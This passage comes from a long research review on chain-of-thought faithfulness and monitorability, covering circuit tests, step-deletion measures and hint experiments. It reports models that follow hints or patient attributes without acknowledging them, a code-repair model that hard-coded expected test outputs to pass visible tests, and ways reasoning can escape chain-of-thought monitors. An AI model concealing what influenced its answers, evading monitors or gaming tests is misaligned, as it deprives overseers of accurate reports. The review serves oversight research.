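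Gao and Gao applied the keep-only test only to the last position in the prompt, where the model gives its answer. At that position, they kept the named heads and the late MLP blocks, and replaced every other head's output with its output on another prompt. The earlier positions ran normally, so the test doesn't show that the circuit can build its own memory of the examples.

| Heads kept at the last position | Margin, labels "foo" and "bar" | Margin, labels "zorp" and "quil" |
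|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

The 79 heads kept 49% and 59% of the margin, which Gao and Gao round to about 60%. The result depends heavily on the replacement values. When they tested an earlier set of 67 heads using averages over ordinary text as the replacement values, that set kept none of the margin and did no better than a random set.

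The 189 heads more than doubled the margin because many of the omitted heads reduce it. The researchers chose the extra 110 heads by looking for ones whose removal lowered the margin on prompts with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food". Such a search tends to leave out heads that reduce the margin, since removing them would raise it.

Whether the 189 heads count as sufficient depends on what they are supposed to explain. If they only need to explain which label the model chose, a larger margin for the same label doesn't matter. But the faithfulness criterion in the GPT-2 study measures how far the circuit's score is from the model's, in either direction. By that measure, the 189 heads are worse than the 79 and worse than an empty circuit. With "foo" and "bar", the 189 heads miss the model's margin by 0.89, while the empty circuit misses it by 0.69.

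The brakes can also affect which label the model chooses. When Gao and Gao removed 24 of them, the average margin nearly tripled, but the model became biased towards whichever label came last. A circuit without brakes would therefore be a poor guide to how the model handles prompts in which the last label is wrong, even if the circuit's average margin is high.

Wu and Barez met the same difficulty with single questions, and their scoring rule penalises a circuit for doing better than the model. Write M for the model's score on the question, M′ for its score on an altered version that lacks the key information, and C for the circuit's score on the original:

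- usual score = (C − M′) / (M − M′)
- their score = 1 − |M − C| / |M − M′|, or 0 if that is negative

On one marketing question, the model gave the right option slightly less probability than the average wrong option, so M was −0.04. M′ was −0.16, and C, the circuit's value, was 0.10. The usual score is about 2.15, which would imply that the circuit recovered more than twice the model's performance. The alternative score is 0, which is more useful here because a circuit that favours the right answer can't explain why the model didn't.

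### Smaller units and sparser models

Features, each of which is supposed to stand for one concept, have so far shown little promise as a compromise between whole components, which may be too general, and single neurons, which may be too variable. Li and Subramani's feature circuits in Gemma 2 2B were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits and equally specific. But on average only 17% of an example's important features belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 9% for neurons and more than 90% for components. Most of the gain over neurons came from the addition task. Using a larger set of features did not make the circuits more consistent.

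Another approach is to train models whose circuits are easier to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned the models to isolate the circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with similar overall performance.

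These circuits passed both tests. When the researchers replaced everything outside a circuit with its average value, the model could still do the task, and when they did the same to the few parts inside the circuit, performance collapsed. They also used a circuit to predict mistakes. One model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Such a prediction is stronger evidence than either test alone because it concerns inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

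The tests still covered one task at a time, so they don't establish that the circuits are specific to those tasks. Sparse models also need far more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They report early results on linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, which would be more useful to anyone explaining a model already in use.

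## Which steps of a chain of thought the answer depends on

The steps in a chain of thought are text, so an investigator can delete, change or isolate them without access to the model's internals. But most of these tests leave the question in the prompt, and the model may be able to answer it without the steps.

### Cutting the chain short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran two early tests on a 175-billion-parameter model. The model answered multiple-choice questions from eight collections, writing roughly four sentences of reasoning each time. In one test, they cut the chain off after each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer immediately. In the other, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued the chain from there.

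In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. In the unaltered chain of thought, the model multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%, the right answer. When a mistake in the chain changed 24% to 20%, the model got 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

The table covers four of the eight collections. The first two columns show the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over the points where the researchers cut or altered the chain.

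| Questions | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 12% | 21% | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The strongest version of the first test removed the whole chain. This changed more than 60% of the answers to the algebra problems, but fewer than 10% of the answers to three collections of science questions. The chain was therefore unnecessary for most of the science answers. Redundancy between steps can't explain this, because no steps remained.

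On the logic questions, the chain changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so a chain can influence a model's answers without improving them much. In all eight collections, mistakes in the chain changed more answers than cuts did. A mistake removes true information and adds false information, so it can mislead a model that didn't need the original sentence.

### Pruning what the right answer does not need

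*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied Pearl's probabilities to reasoning steps. One sample problem is to compute 99² + 99 + 1. A model could get the answer, 9,901, by squaring 99 to get 9,801 and then adding 100, or by rewriting the sum as 99 × 100 + 1.

Write S for a chain, S′ for the same chain with one step altered and the later steps rewritten to follow from it, and y for the right answer. The definitions are:

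- PS = P( S gives y | the original chain gave a wrong answer )
- PN = P( S′ does not give y | S gave y )
- PNS = P( S gives y and S′ does not )

PS applies to a whole chain, while PN and PNS apply to one step of it. If S always gives the right answer, PNS is simply 1 − P( S′ gives y ), which suggests a procedure for pruning:

1. Check that the chain leads to the right answer. If it does, treat PS as 1. If not, stop.
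2. For each step in order, have a model write an alternative and continue from there, several times over. The new steps must differ in meaning from those they replace.
3. Have a model score each new chain on its logic as well as its answer. The step's PNS is 1 minus the average score.
4. Keep the step if its PNS is above a threshold, and otherwise drop it.

With Qwen-2.5-72B as the model, the results were as follows.

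| Questions | Steps before | Steps after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-8k (school arithmetic) | 8.1 | 2.0 | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.7 | 3.0 | 69.7% | 74.5% |
| MATH-500 | 9.2 | 5.1 | 82.6% | 87.4% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 12.5 | 12.3 | 16.7% | 23.3% |

The procedure requires the right answer, so these gains in accuracy don't show that pruning would help with a new question. Yu and colleagues tested that separately by giving models pruned chains as examples. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 93.2% to 96.2% while it used less than a quarter as many words, but Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.2%. They also trained a small reasoning model on pruned chains. Its accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.2%, and its chains shrank from 77 steps to 33. Training on the unpruned chains raised accuracy more, to 81.6%, but the chains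 had 55 steps. Many steps can evidently be removed, but the effect on accuracy varies.

The procedure measures necessity and sufficiency against the right answer, which may not be the answer the model gave. If the model answers 9,900 when the right answer is 9,901, the procedure stops at the first check and gives no explanation. Even when the model is right, a step counts as unnecessary if another route would have reached the same answer. Squaring 99 is unnecessary because factoring also works, even if the model relied on squaring. The pruned chain is a short argument for the right answer, and it may leave out steps that led the model there.

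### Deleting one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, looked at the answers that models actually gave. They tested 16 models on up to six tasks by deleting each sentence of a chain in turn, presenting each sentence alone, and shuffling the sentences. Necessity is the share of sentences whose deletion changed the answer, and sufficiency is the share that recovered the answer on their own. The overall score, necessity × (1 − sufficiency), is highest when every sentence is needed and none is enough, so a chain with redundant steps scores badly by design.

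| Model | Sentiment: necessity | Sentiment: sufficiency | Arithmetic: necessity | Arithmetic: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

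Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "decorative" when single steps rarely matter and the chain doesn't improve accuracy. They contrast it with genuine reasoning, and their examples include MiniMax at 37% and DeepSeek-R1 at 91%, but those figures come from different tasks. The two models are nearly level on sentiment, while on arithmetic MiniMax is at 28% and DeepSeek-R1 at 91%.

The sufficiency test is weaker than its name suggests, because the prompt still included the film review or the arithmetic problem. GPT-5.4 may have reached 98.2% only because it can tell whether a review is positive without any reasoning.

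The figures for o4-mini are suspicious for the opposite reason. Sentiment has only two possible answers, so random guessing would recover the original one about half the time. o4-mini recovered it only 1.6% of the time, even though it was given the review, and shuffling the sentences changed 91% of its answers. A likely explanation is that many replies contained no readable answer and the software counted them as changes. Basu and Chakraborty had already found an error of this kind in how their software read Claude's answers on a news task, and correcting it lowered Claude's step necessity from 73% to 3.5%. These doubts weaken their conclusion that reinforcement learning produces genuine reasoning, since o4-mini is their leading example.

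A different problem is that a step can score low on necessity even when the answer depended on it. The paper opens with an 11-step medical diagnosis and the question of whether the model would change its answer without step 3, a blood test result. But step 11 states the diagnosis, so a model that sees the other ten steps can copy it, even if step 3 influenced step 11 when the model first wrote the chain. Deleting a sentence while the later ones stay fixed measures its direct effect on the answer and misses any effect that passed through the later sentences.

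### A chain that derives the answer twice

Basu and Chakraborty recognise that redundant reasoning would also produce low necessity, but argue against this explanation. Suppose a model has k independent routes to its answer, each enough on its own. Removing one step disrupts at most 1/k of the routes, so they infer that necessity is at most 1/k, and k at most 1/necessity. They conclude that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on sentiment would imply at least 1,000 routes, and reject redundancy because that number is absurd.

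The last inference mistakes an upper bound for a lower bound. The inequality implies that k is at most 1,000, so there could be just two routes. The first inference also fails, because the share of routes disrupted is not the probability that the answer changes. If either of two routes is enough on its own, disrupting one doesn't change the answer, so necessity is zero, not one half.

Suppose a chain of thought computes 99² + 99 + 1 twice, first by squaring and then by factoring. The table compares a model that relies on the chain with one that can compute the answer without it.

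| Derivations left in the chain | Answer if the model needs the chain | Answer if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 9,901 | 9,901 |
| Squaring only | 9,901 | 9,901 |
| Factoring only | 9,901 | 9,901 |
| Neither | Wrong | 9,901 |

The two models differ only in the last row, which deleting one sentence at a time never tests. Neither model needs both derivations, but the first model's answer depends on having at least one of them. GPT-5.4's reasoning about film reviews may well have no effect on its answers, but its low score can't show that.

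Removing the whole chain is more informative. DeepSeek-V3.2 was about as accurate on sentiment without a chain as with one. Kimi scored 96% on arithmetic with a chain and 2% without, although deleting a single sentence changed only 1.4% of its answers. Basu and Chakraborty call this pattern "scaffolding", and the sentences seem to be jointly necessary, though rarely individually. However, Kimi also scored 3% on sentiment without a chain, far below chance, and 0% when the format instructions were more explicit. Unreadable replies are again a likely cause. They may also explain the low arithmetic score, so that result needs checking.

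Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, use a test that can detect a second derivation. They slightly change the numbers in a step, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those changed too. Each time they ask for the answer straight after the step and measure the change in the model's confidence in its original answer:

score = ½ × ( size of change, earlier steps intact + size of change, earlier steps altered )

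Suppose a model can't do the sum unaided but answers correctly when given any sound derivation. The squaring derivation comes first, so altering it makes the answer wrong in both conditions, and it scores 1. Altering the factoring derivation changes the answer only when the squaring is wrong, so it also gets credit, with a score of ½.

A step that works only together with earlier steps also scores ½, so the average, like a Shapley value, doesn't distinguish redundancy from joint need. A step can score zero in both conditions if it duplicates one earlier step and depends on another. Income in the loan example likewise duplicated the guarantor and depended on credit history.

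On a set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6. Some of these low-scoring steps appeared to be the model checking its own work. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers before a correct check, and the model gave the wrong answer despite the check. When they removed the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps together, the model kept most of its accuracy. This is stronger evidence than the separate scores that those steps were dispensable, because removing them together also removes many combinations of steps that duplicate one another.

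### When the model repairs the chain

A model may detect errors inserted into its reasoning and still reach the right answer. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) inserted one to five wrong continuations into Phi-4-reasoning-plus's chain of thought, and the model still answered 96% to 98% of a set of logic problems correctly. An unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignored the inserted text, because it has to process a wrong statement to reject it. A test that counted changed answers would nevertheless classify those passages as unimportant.

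If a model recomputes the result of a step deleted from its chain of thought, the repair resembles a backup mechanism and the self-repair that later layers carry out inside a network. The model's answer in the original run may still have depended on the deleted step.

Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that their estimates would be biased if the model compensated for deleted sentences. Shuffling the sentences gave results consistent with deleting them, which they take as evidence against systematic compensation. This evidence is weak, because a model that can fill in a missing sentence can probably also handle sentences in the wrong order.

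Each way of limiting repair has a drawback. Lanham and colleagues let the model rewrite everything after a mistake, which captures effects on later steps but also lets the model recover. Freezing the later steps prevents a written correction, but those steps may already contain the answer. Yu and colleagues require the rewritten steps to differ in meaning from the originals, so the model can't restore the removed content, though it can still reach the answer another way. Macar, Bogdan and Rajamanoharan (2025), in *Thought Branches*, resample a chain repeatedly to measure a sentence's resilience, roughly how persistently its content comes back. A sentence whose content keeps returning may be important even if deleting it once doesn't change the answer.

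### Three requirements for the whole chain

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, test the chain as a unit. They argue that in faithful reasoning, information should pass from the prompt P to the chain C and from there to the answer A, with no direct shortcut from P to A. This gives three requirements:

| Requirement | Definition | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | H(A given C) is low: the chain leaves little uncertainty about the answer | A vague or irrelevant chain |
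| Completeness | I(P; A given C) is near zero: the prompt says little more about the answer once the chain is known | An influence from the prompt that is missing from the chain |
| Necessity | Altering C changes A | A justification written for an answer already fixed |

Whether a chain of thought is necessary, whether it is sufficient, and whether it reports everything that affected the answer are independent questions. A clear argument for an answer the model had already reached is sufficient but not necessary. A chain can also be necessary and still omit something in the prompt that affected the answer.

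To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues test how well a separate model can predict the answer from the chain. To measure the other two, they block the answer's access to either the prompt or the chain and record how much the model's output probabilities change. Blocking the prompt is a keep-only test of the chain, and blocking the chain is a removal test. They also use gradients to estimate how sensitive the answer is to each part of the text.

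The keep-only version prevents the answer from drawing directly on the prompt, but information from the prompt can still reach the answer through the network's internal states at the chain's words. The network computed those states using the prompt, so they can carry information that the chain's text never mentions.

These measures need checking against cases where researchers already know which chain is more faithful. Jia and colleagues used questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer. Four other models judged that Qwen3-8B's chains acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's in 54.3%. The sufficiency measure and the gradient measures correctly ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the removal test ranked it as less faithful.

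Redundancy may be the reason. When a chain openly repeats a hint from the prompt, removing the chain still leaves the hint in the prompt, so the answer hardly changes and the chain looks unnecessary. Jia and colleagues say only that the measure has a bias. The check is also narrow, since it compares two models and defines faithfulness as acknowledging a hint.

They then changed how models learn. Their most consistent method, CoT Gradient, lets only the positions in the chain contribute directly to updates of the model's weights. They tried it in three settings:

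- In arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time, ordinary training taught the model to follow hints without mentioning them. CoT Gradient made it mention them more often and answer more accurately when they were wrong.
- In a code-repair task that rewarded passing visible tests, models learned to store the expected outputs in a table. Nearly all the visible tests passed, but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the chain almost never included the table; after CoT Gradient, it usually did.
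- In a mathematics task with no hints during training, both methods later followed wrong hints about equally often. With CoT Gradient the chain continued to mention them.

The code result is less useful for oversight than it sounds, because the table was already visible in the final program. In the published examples, the chain contained a draft of that program, so it would reveal a lot about the answer without explaining why the model cheated. The mathematics result is better evidence because the model had not been trained on such hints. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) also found trade-offs between kinds of faithfulness, which is a reason not to rely on any single score.

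### Dependence between the steps

The newest of these measures, which Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) set out in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, looks at how steps depend on one another as well as how the answer depends on them. A language model reads the chain and assigns each step a supporting set, a minimal set of earlier steps from which it follows. It does the same for the answer. Steps with no path to the answer are "off-path". The method then makes two comparisons for each step and for the answer:

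- D₁ is how much the model's predictions change when it loses every earlier step outside the supporting set.
- D₂ is how much they change when it then loses the supporting set too.

Unfaithfulness is D₁ / (D₁ + D₂), with both terms summed over the chain. It is high when the model relies on earlier text that doesn't logically support what it writes next. Inefficiency is the share of all this dependence that belongs to off-path steps.

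Liu and colleagues tested whether the scores respond to known changes. They told Qwen3-30B that an expert had endorsed its original answer and instructed it not to mention this. On one mathematics dataset, unfaithfulness at the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0%, but the whole-chain score did not rise. When they secretly supplied an outline of the reasoning, the whole-chain score rose from 17.7% to 18.9%, and from 26.0% to 32.8% on questions that require combining facts. Telling the model to avoid irrelevant steps halved its inefficiency on the mathematics dataset.

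Neither score was consistently related to whether answers were right. Removing all the off-path steps and asking for a new answer changed accuracy by no more than half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. The supporting sets also seem fairly stable, since three models agreed on about 90% of the links between steps.

The measure's weakness is that it records only one supporting set for each step. In the chain that works out 9,901 twice, the method might choose the factoring as support for the answer. The squaring would then be off-path and count as inefficient. If the model became more confident because the two derivations agreed, that extra confidence would count as unfaithful, even though the chain shows both derivations. Recording every minimal supporting set would fix this, but the number of sets can grow quickly with the length of the chain.

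## Whether a chain of thought the model needs reveals what influenced it

People who read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour need to know when a chain can omit something that changed the answer, even though the model needs the chain to reach that answer. Researchers study this as monitorability, which is how well a human or machine reading the chain can predict a specified property of the model's behaviour. In most of the studies below, that property is whether a particular factor in the prompt influenced the answer.

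### Hints that go unmentioned

In the standard experiment, a model answers a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. If the model chooses A only when given the hint, the hint was apparently necessary for that answer. The experimenter then checks whether the model mentioned the hint in its chain of thought. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two papers that found hints and biased prompts could change a model's answer without the model acknowledging them in its reasoning: *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025).

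Newer models still do this. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave misleading hints to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Of the 10,506 responses that followed a hint, 11.8% mentioned it neither in the reasoning nor in the final answer. A monitor that read only the final answers would have missed more than half of the responses that followed a hint. By a rough keyword count in *Lie to Me* (2026), Step-3.5-Flash acknowledged hints in 97.8% of its reasoning but only 3.0% of its answers.

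### When the model needs its reasoning

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. A model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out, so its chain of thought can be a rationalisation, written to justify an answer it already has. If a task is too hard to do without writing out the steps, the chain is part of the computation, and the model can't easily leave those steps out. They found that models had much more difficulty evading monitors when the task required them to reason in the chain.

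Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated the hint experiments with 11 models from six families. When given a simple hint, every model gave the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint more often than it gave that answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. When following the hint required a calculation, the largest difference was 5 points, and models that followed the hint showed the calculation. But, as Dhoot points out, models may have ignored the harder hints because they couldn't work them out. The low rate of hidden use therefore doesn't show that models can't hide their use of harder hints.

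METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, avoided this problem in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It chose mathematics questions that a model had got wrong ten times out of ten, added a clue to the answer, and used a prompt that made the model follow clues reliably. The answers were whole numbers, which are hard to guess, so a right answer meant the model had used the clue. In 21,272 runs where the model needed its chain of thought to work out the clue, METR found only three in which the model might have concealed what it was doing.

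A run passed this test if the model either mentioned the clue or showed the main steps of working it out. Models often failed the stricter test of acknowledging the clue, even when the clue was complex. But another model, given the question and the chain but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. A chain can therefore be easy to monitor even if the model never acknowledges the source of its answer.

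Whether a task requires a chain of thought also depends on the model. Most of Dhoot's models needed one to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Even when a model could work out a hint silently, it usually didn't. Across all combinations of model and hint, when models followed a hint, they concealed it less than 30% of the time. They therefore revealed hints partly out of habit, not only because they needed the chain of thought. Dhoot warns that this habit could disappear if developers trained models against monitors.

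### Needed for the answer or needed for the factor

The models in METR's experiment needed their chains to process the clue itself. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that a model can need its chain to reach an answer without needing it to process the factor a monitor is looking for. They distinguish four levels of necessity. In their example, a model diagnoses a patient from symptoms, laboratory values and characteristics such as age, and the monitor has to determine whether age influenced the diagnosis.

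| Level | What the model needs the chain for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The case is easy enough to diagnose without reasoning |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model has to convert the laboratory values into familiar units, but can then take age into account all at once |
| 2 | Processing the factor | Age subtly biases the reasoning along the way, so the model can't add its influence separately |
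| 3.m | Processing the factor in at least m consecutive forward passes devoted mainly to it | The model has to work through the implications of the patient's age |

A forward pass is one run through the network, which produces one word or piece of a word. Each level includes the requirements of the levels before it. From Level 1 upwards, the chain can't be a rationalisation, because the model had no answer to justify before it wrote the chain. But only Level 3.m requires the model to use a stretch of its reasoning to consider age, and even then what it writes need not mention age.

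### How many answers a factor must have influenced

To find unreported influences, an investigator first needs to know how often a factor had an influence. Write p11 for the share of responses that give the right diagnosis when the prompt includes the attribute, and p01 for the share when it doesn't. The model writes a chain of thought in both cases. Bürger and colleagues then calculate

R = (p11 − p01) / p11

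They assume that when the attribute is present, the model reaches the right answer without the attribute's help no more often than when it is absent. Under this assumption, R is the smallest possible share of right answers that the attribute influenced. Epidemiologists call R the excess fraction, and it equals Tian and Pearl's lower bound on the probability of necessity.

Suppose a model gets a case right 50% of the time with the attribute and 38% of the time without it. R is 0.12 / 0.50 = 0.24, so the attribute influenced at least 24 of every 100 right answers. The next step is to count how often the model credits the attribute, meaning that it uses the attribute in its written reasoning. The score, which Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, also use in OpenAI's tests, is

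score = min( 1, share of right answers whose chain credits the attribute / R )

If only 1% of the chains cite the attribute as a reason, the score is 0.01 / 0.24, or about 0.04. Any score below 1 counts as a failure, because the attribute must have influenced the answer more often than the chains cited it.

To measure failures at Level 1, Bürger and colleagues further restrict the cases to those where the probability of the right answer is below 0.01 when the model is asked to answer immediately, without a chain. They also require p11 − p01 to be above 0.08, because smaller effects are hard to estimate and a good explanation may not have to mention a factor that only occasionally tips a close decision.

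R measures the effect of removing the hint, so it is lower when the model could have answered correctly without it. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a model follows a correct hint 80% of the time and, independently of whether it does, would get the right answer on its own 25% of the time. It is therefore right 85% of the time with the hint and 25% without it, which makes R about 0.71. But the model follows the hint in about 94% of its right answers. R is lower than this because it excludes responses in which the model follows the hint but would have been right anyway.

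Fu and colleagues also prove that the score is only an upper bound on how often a monitor detects the answers that a factor caused, so low scores are much better evidence than high ones. In the example with R = 0.24, a model that credits the attribute in 24 of every 100 right answers gets a perfect score of 1, but it might have given all 24 of those answers without the attribute. If it credits the attribute in only 1 of 100, it has done so in at most one of the 24 or more answers that needed it.

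Whether training seems to work can depend on which bound the score uses. Fu and colleagues trained models to describe the influences on their answers, and the models' scores generally improved. On one group of tasks, however, Qwen3.5-4B's score rose by 12 points when based on the upper bound but fell by 6 when based on the matching lower bound.

### A patient's sex and a query about thyroxine

Bürger and colleagues looked for hard tasks with many possible answers, so that a model would rarely be right without a chain of thought. In the main task, a model chose among ten thyroid diagnoses using 22 attributes from real patients' records. The researchers tested an attribute by deleting its sentence from the prompt. For each case that passed a first screening, they sampled 2,000 chains with the sentence and 2,000 without it.

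They used half of the chains to select cases with a large enough effect and the other half to calculate the scores. Using the same chains for both would have favoured cases where chance had exaggerated the effect, raising R and making the model look worse than it was.

A second model read each chain and judged whether the attribute played a part in the reasoning or only appeared in the opening summary of the patient. Its labels agreed with human labels 93% to 95% of the time. The human labellers counted borderline cases as part of the reasoning, which favours the model under test.

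The model Qwen3-8B almost never credited two of the attributes that influenced it, and both had scores close to zero at Level 1. One was the patient's sex, which influenced at least 19% of the correct responses. The other, which influenced at least 24%, recorded whether there was a query about the patient's use of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. On a synthetic dataset with 48 diseases, the model also credited age and sex far too rarely.

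The 19% and 24% are averages over only the patients for whom deleting the sentence lowered the rate of right answers by more than 8 points. For one diagnosis that the researchers examined more closely, only 13 patients met this criterion for sex and 14 for the thyroxine query. The results are good evidence that such failures exist, but they don't show how common the failures are across all patients.

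Deleting a sentence also raises the usual problem of what to put in the factor's place. The experiment compared prompts that gave the patient's sex with prompts that left it out, so it doesn't show that the model treats men and women differently. Part of the effect may come from the wording. The researchers required an effect in more than five patients with the same diagnosis, which excludes quirks of a single prompt but not effects of the sentence's wording, which is much the same in every prompt. In the published examples, the thyroxine sentence states only that the patient has no such query, which has little obvious bearing on the diagnosis. The chain would still have failed to report an influence from the wording, but it would be odd to call that influence a reason for the diagnosis.

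The same study casts some doubt on whether rationalisation fully explains the hint experiments. In some cases, two of the smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, gave the hinted answer with a chain of thought but almost never without one. Their chains still credited the hint less often than it must have influenced the answer.

### Why no single response can be labelled

One published chain of thought concerns a 61-year-old man with a mildly underactive thyroid. It mentions the patient's sex only at the start and reaches the right diagnosis, compensated hypothyroidism. In a run with the patient's sex removed, the model's answer was primary hypothyroidism instead. This difference alone doesn't show that the patient's sex decided the first answer or that the model concealed its influence.

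Bürger and colleagues explain why comparing responses with and without an attribute can establish that a share of them depended on it, but not which ones. The model picks its words partly at random, so its answer can change between two runs of the same prompt. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because a small change near the start can change the rest of the chain even if the attribute is irrelevant. Two runs could also produce identical chains with the attribute present and then differ when it is absent, so a test based on changed answers would give opposite results for the same chain.

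METR could judge single runs because its models had never solved the questions without a clue. When p01 is zero, R is 1, and every right answer depends on the clue. Most real decisions are more like the thyroid cases, since a model can often reach the same answer when any one piece of evidence is removed.

### Whether the influence bypassed the chain

The thyroid results so far are at Level 1, so the model may have done the difficult part of the diagnosis in its chain and taken the patient's sex into account separately at the end. To test this, Bürger and colleagues used the following procedure on patients with compensated hypothyroidism:

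1. Take a chain that the model wrote when the prompt did not include the attribute.
2. Stop the chain at 20 evenly spaced points and ask for an answer at each. Find the earliest point after which the model's preferred answer stays the same.
3. At that point, add the attribute to the prompt but freeze the chain, including the internal states that the model computed while writing it.
4. Measure how much the probability of the right diagnosis changes.

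The result is a direct effect, here with the chain held fixed instead of the later layers of a network. If the model could add the attribute's influence after the reasoning, the direct effect would be about as large as the total effect, p11 − p01. The direct effect was about 7% of the total for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query, so most of the influence seems to have passed through the chain. This puts these failures at Level 2 or higher.

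In another test, the researchers froze only the words of the chain, so that the model could recompute its internal states with access to the attribute. The direct effect rose to only 8% of the total for sex and 22% for the query. This suggests that the attributes influenced the decision mostly by changing what the model wrote, even though it hardly ever wrote that they mattered.

The choice of stopping point may have made the direct effects look smaller than they are. By that point the model has settled on an answer, and in most chains the probability of the right answer rises in a sudden jump. Just after the jump, the frozen text may already favour one diagnosis so strongly that no added attribute could change it. The researchers chose the earliest settled point to limit this problem, but with only 20 points per chain they could locate it only roughly. At an earlier point, the model might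 not yet have done the reasoning it needs for any diagnosis.

Bürger and colleagues suggest three ways in which an attribute could influence a chain without appearing in its reasoning:

- It could subtly bias the computation towards one answer. Macar and colleagues had raised a similar possibility for hints, whose influence might build up silently over many sentences.
- The model could use it implicitly. The normal range for a laboratory value may differ between men and women, for example, and the model may apply the right range without explaining why.
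- The model could reason about it internally without writing that reasoning down.

Silently using the right range for a man would be sound medicine, and few doctors would write it out, but a hidden bias towards one diagnosis would be a fault. The scores can't show which was at work, and the study didn't test this. In separate experiments, *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) found that monitors could miss far more influences when the prompt contained only a casual nudge than when it gave explicit instructions.

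The judge in the thyroid study looked only for explicit use of the attribute in the reasoning. A more capable monitor might infer an influence that the model never states, as METR's detector did with clues. This seems harder when the influence is a patient's sex, which leaves no obvious gap in the argument, but the study doesn't rule it out.

### When monitoring should work

Bürger and colleagues studied only harmless tasks, as a stand-in for the misbehaviour that developers want to catch. The experiments took about 5,000 GPU hours, which limited the study to models of at most 31 billion parameters. Their method does not establish that an attribute had no influence, so a model could get a perfect score by citing every attribute as an influence in every chain of thought.

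They hypothesise that monitoring will become reliable at Level 3.m when m is large enough, meaning that the model has to spend a long, unbroken stretch of computation on the thing the monitor is looking for. They make exceptions for models trained against monitors, models with strong control over what they write in their chains, and models whose reasoning is illegible. The hypothesis would reconcile their results with earlier ones. They think Emmons and colleagues' tasks were very likely at this level, although nobody measured it. METR's harder clues probably were too, since a model had to work through several steps to get an answer from them.

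A model may need its chain of thought to understand a difficult programming task and realise that it can't solve it honestly. If it then cheats by simply writing the expected test results into its program, it may not need the chain to plan the cheating, so a monitor might find no sign of a plan. A more complicated way of cheating would take more planning, which would show in the chain if the hypothesis is right.

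The hypothesis is plausible but hard to test as stated, because it doesn't specify m. If someone found a failure with m = 50, a defender could always reply that 50 was too small. It would also be difficult to show that a forward pass was "primarily dedicated" to one factor, since that is a claim about the network's internal computation.

### OpenAI's evaluations

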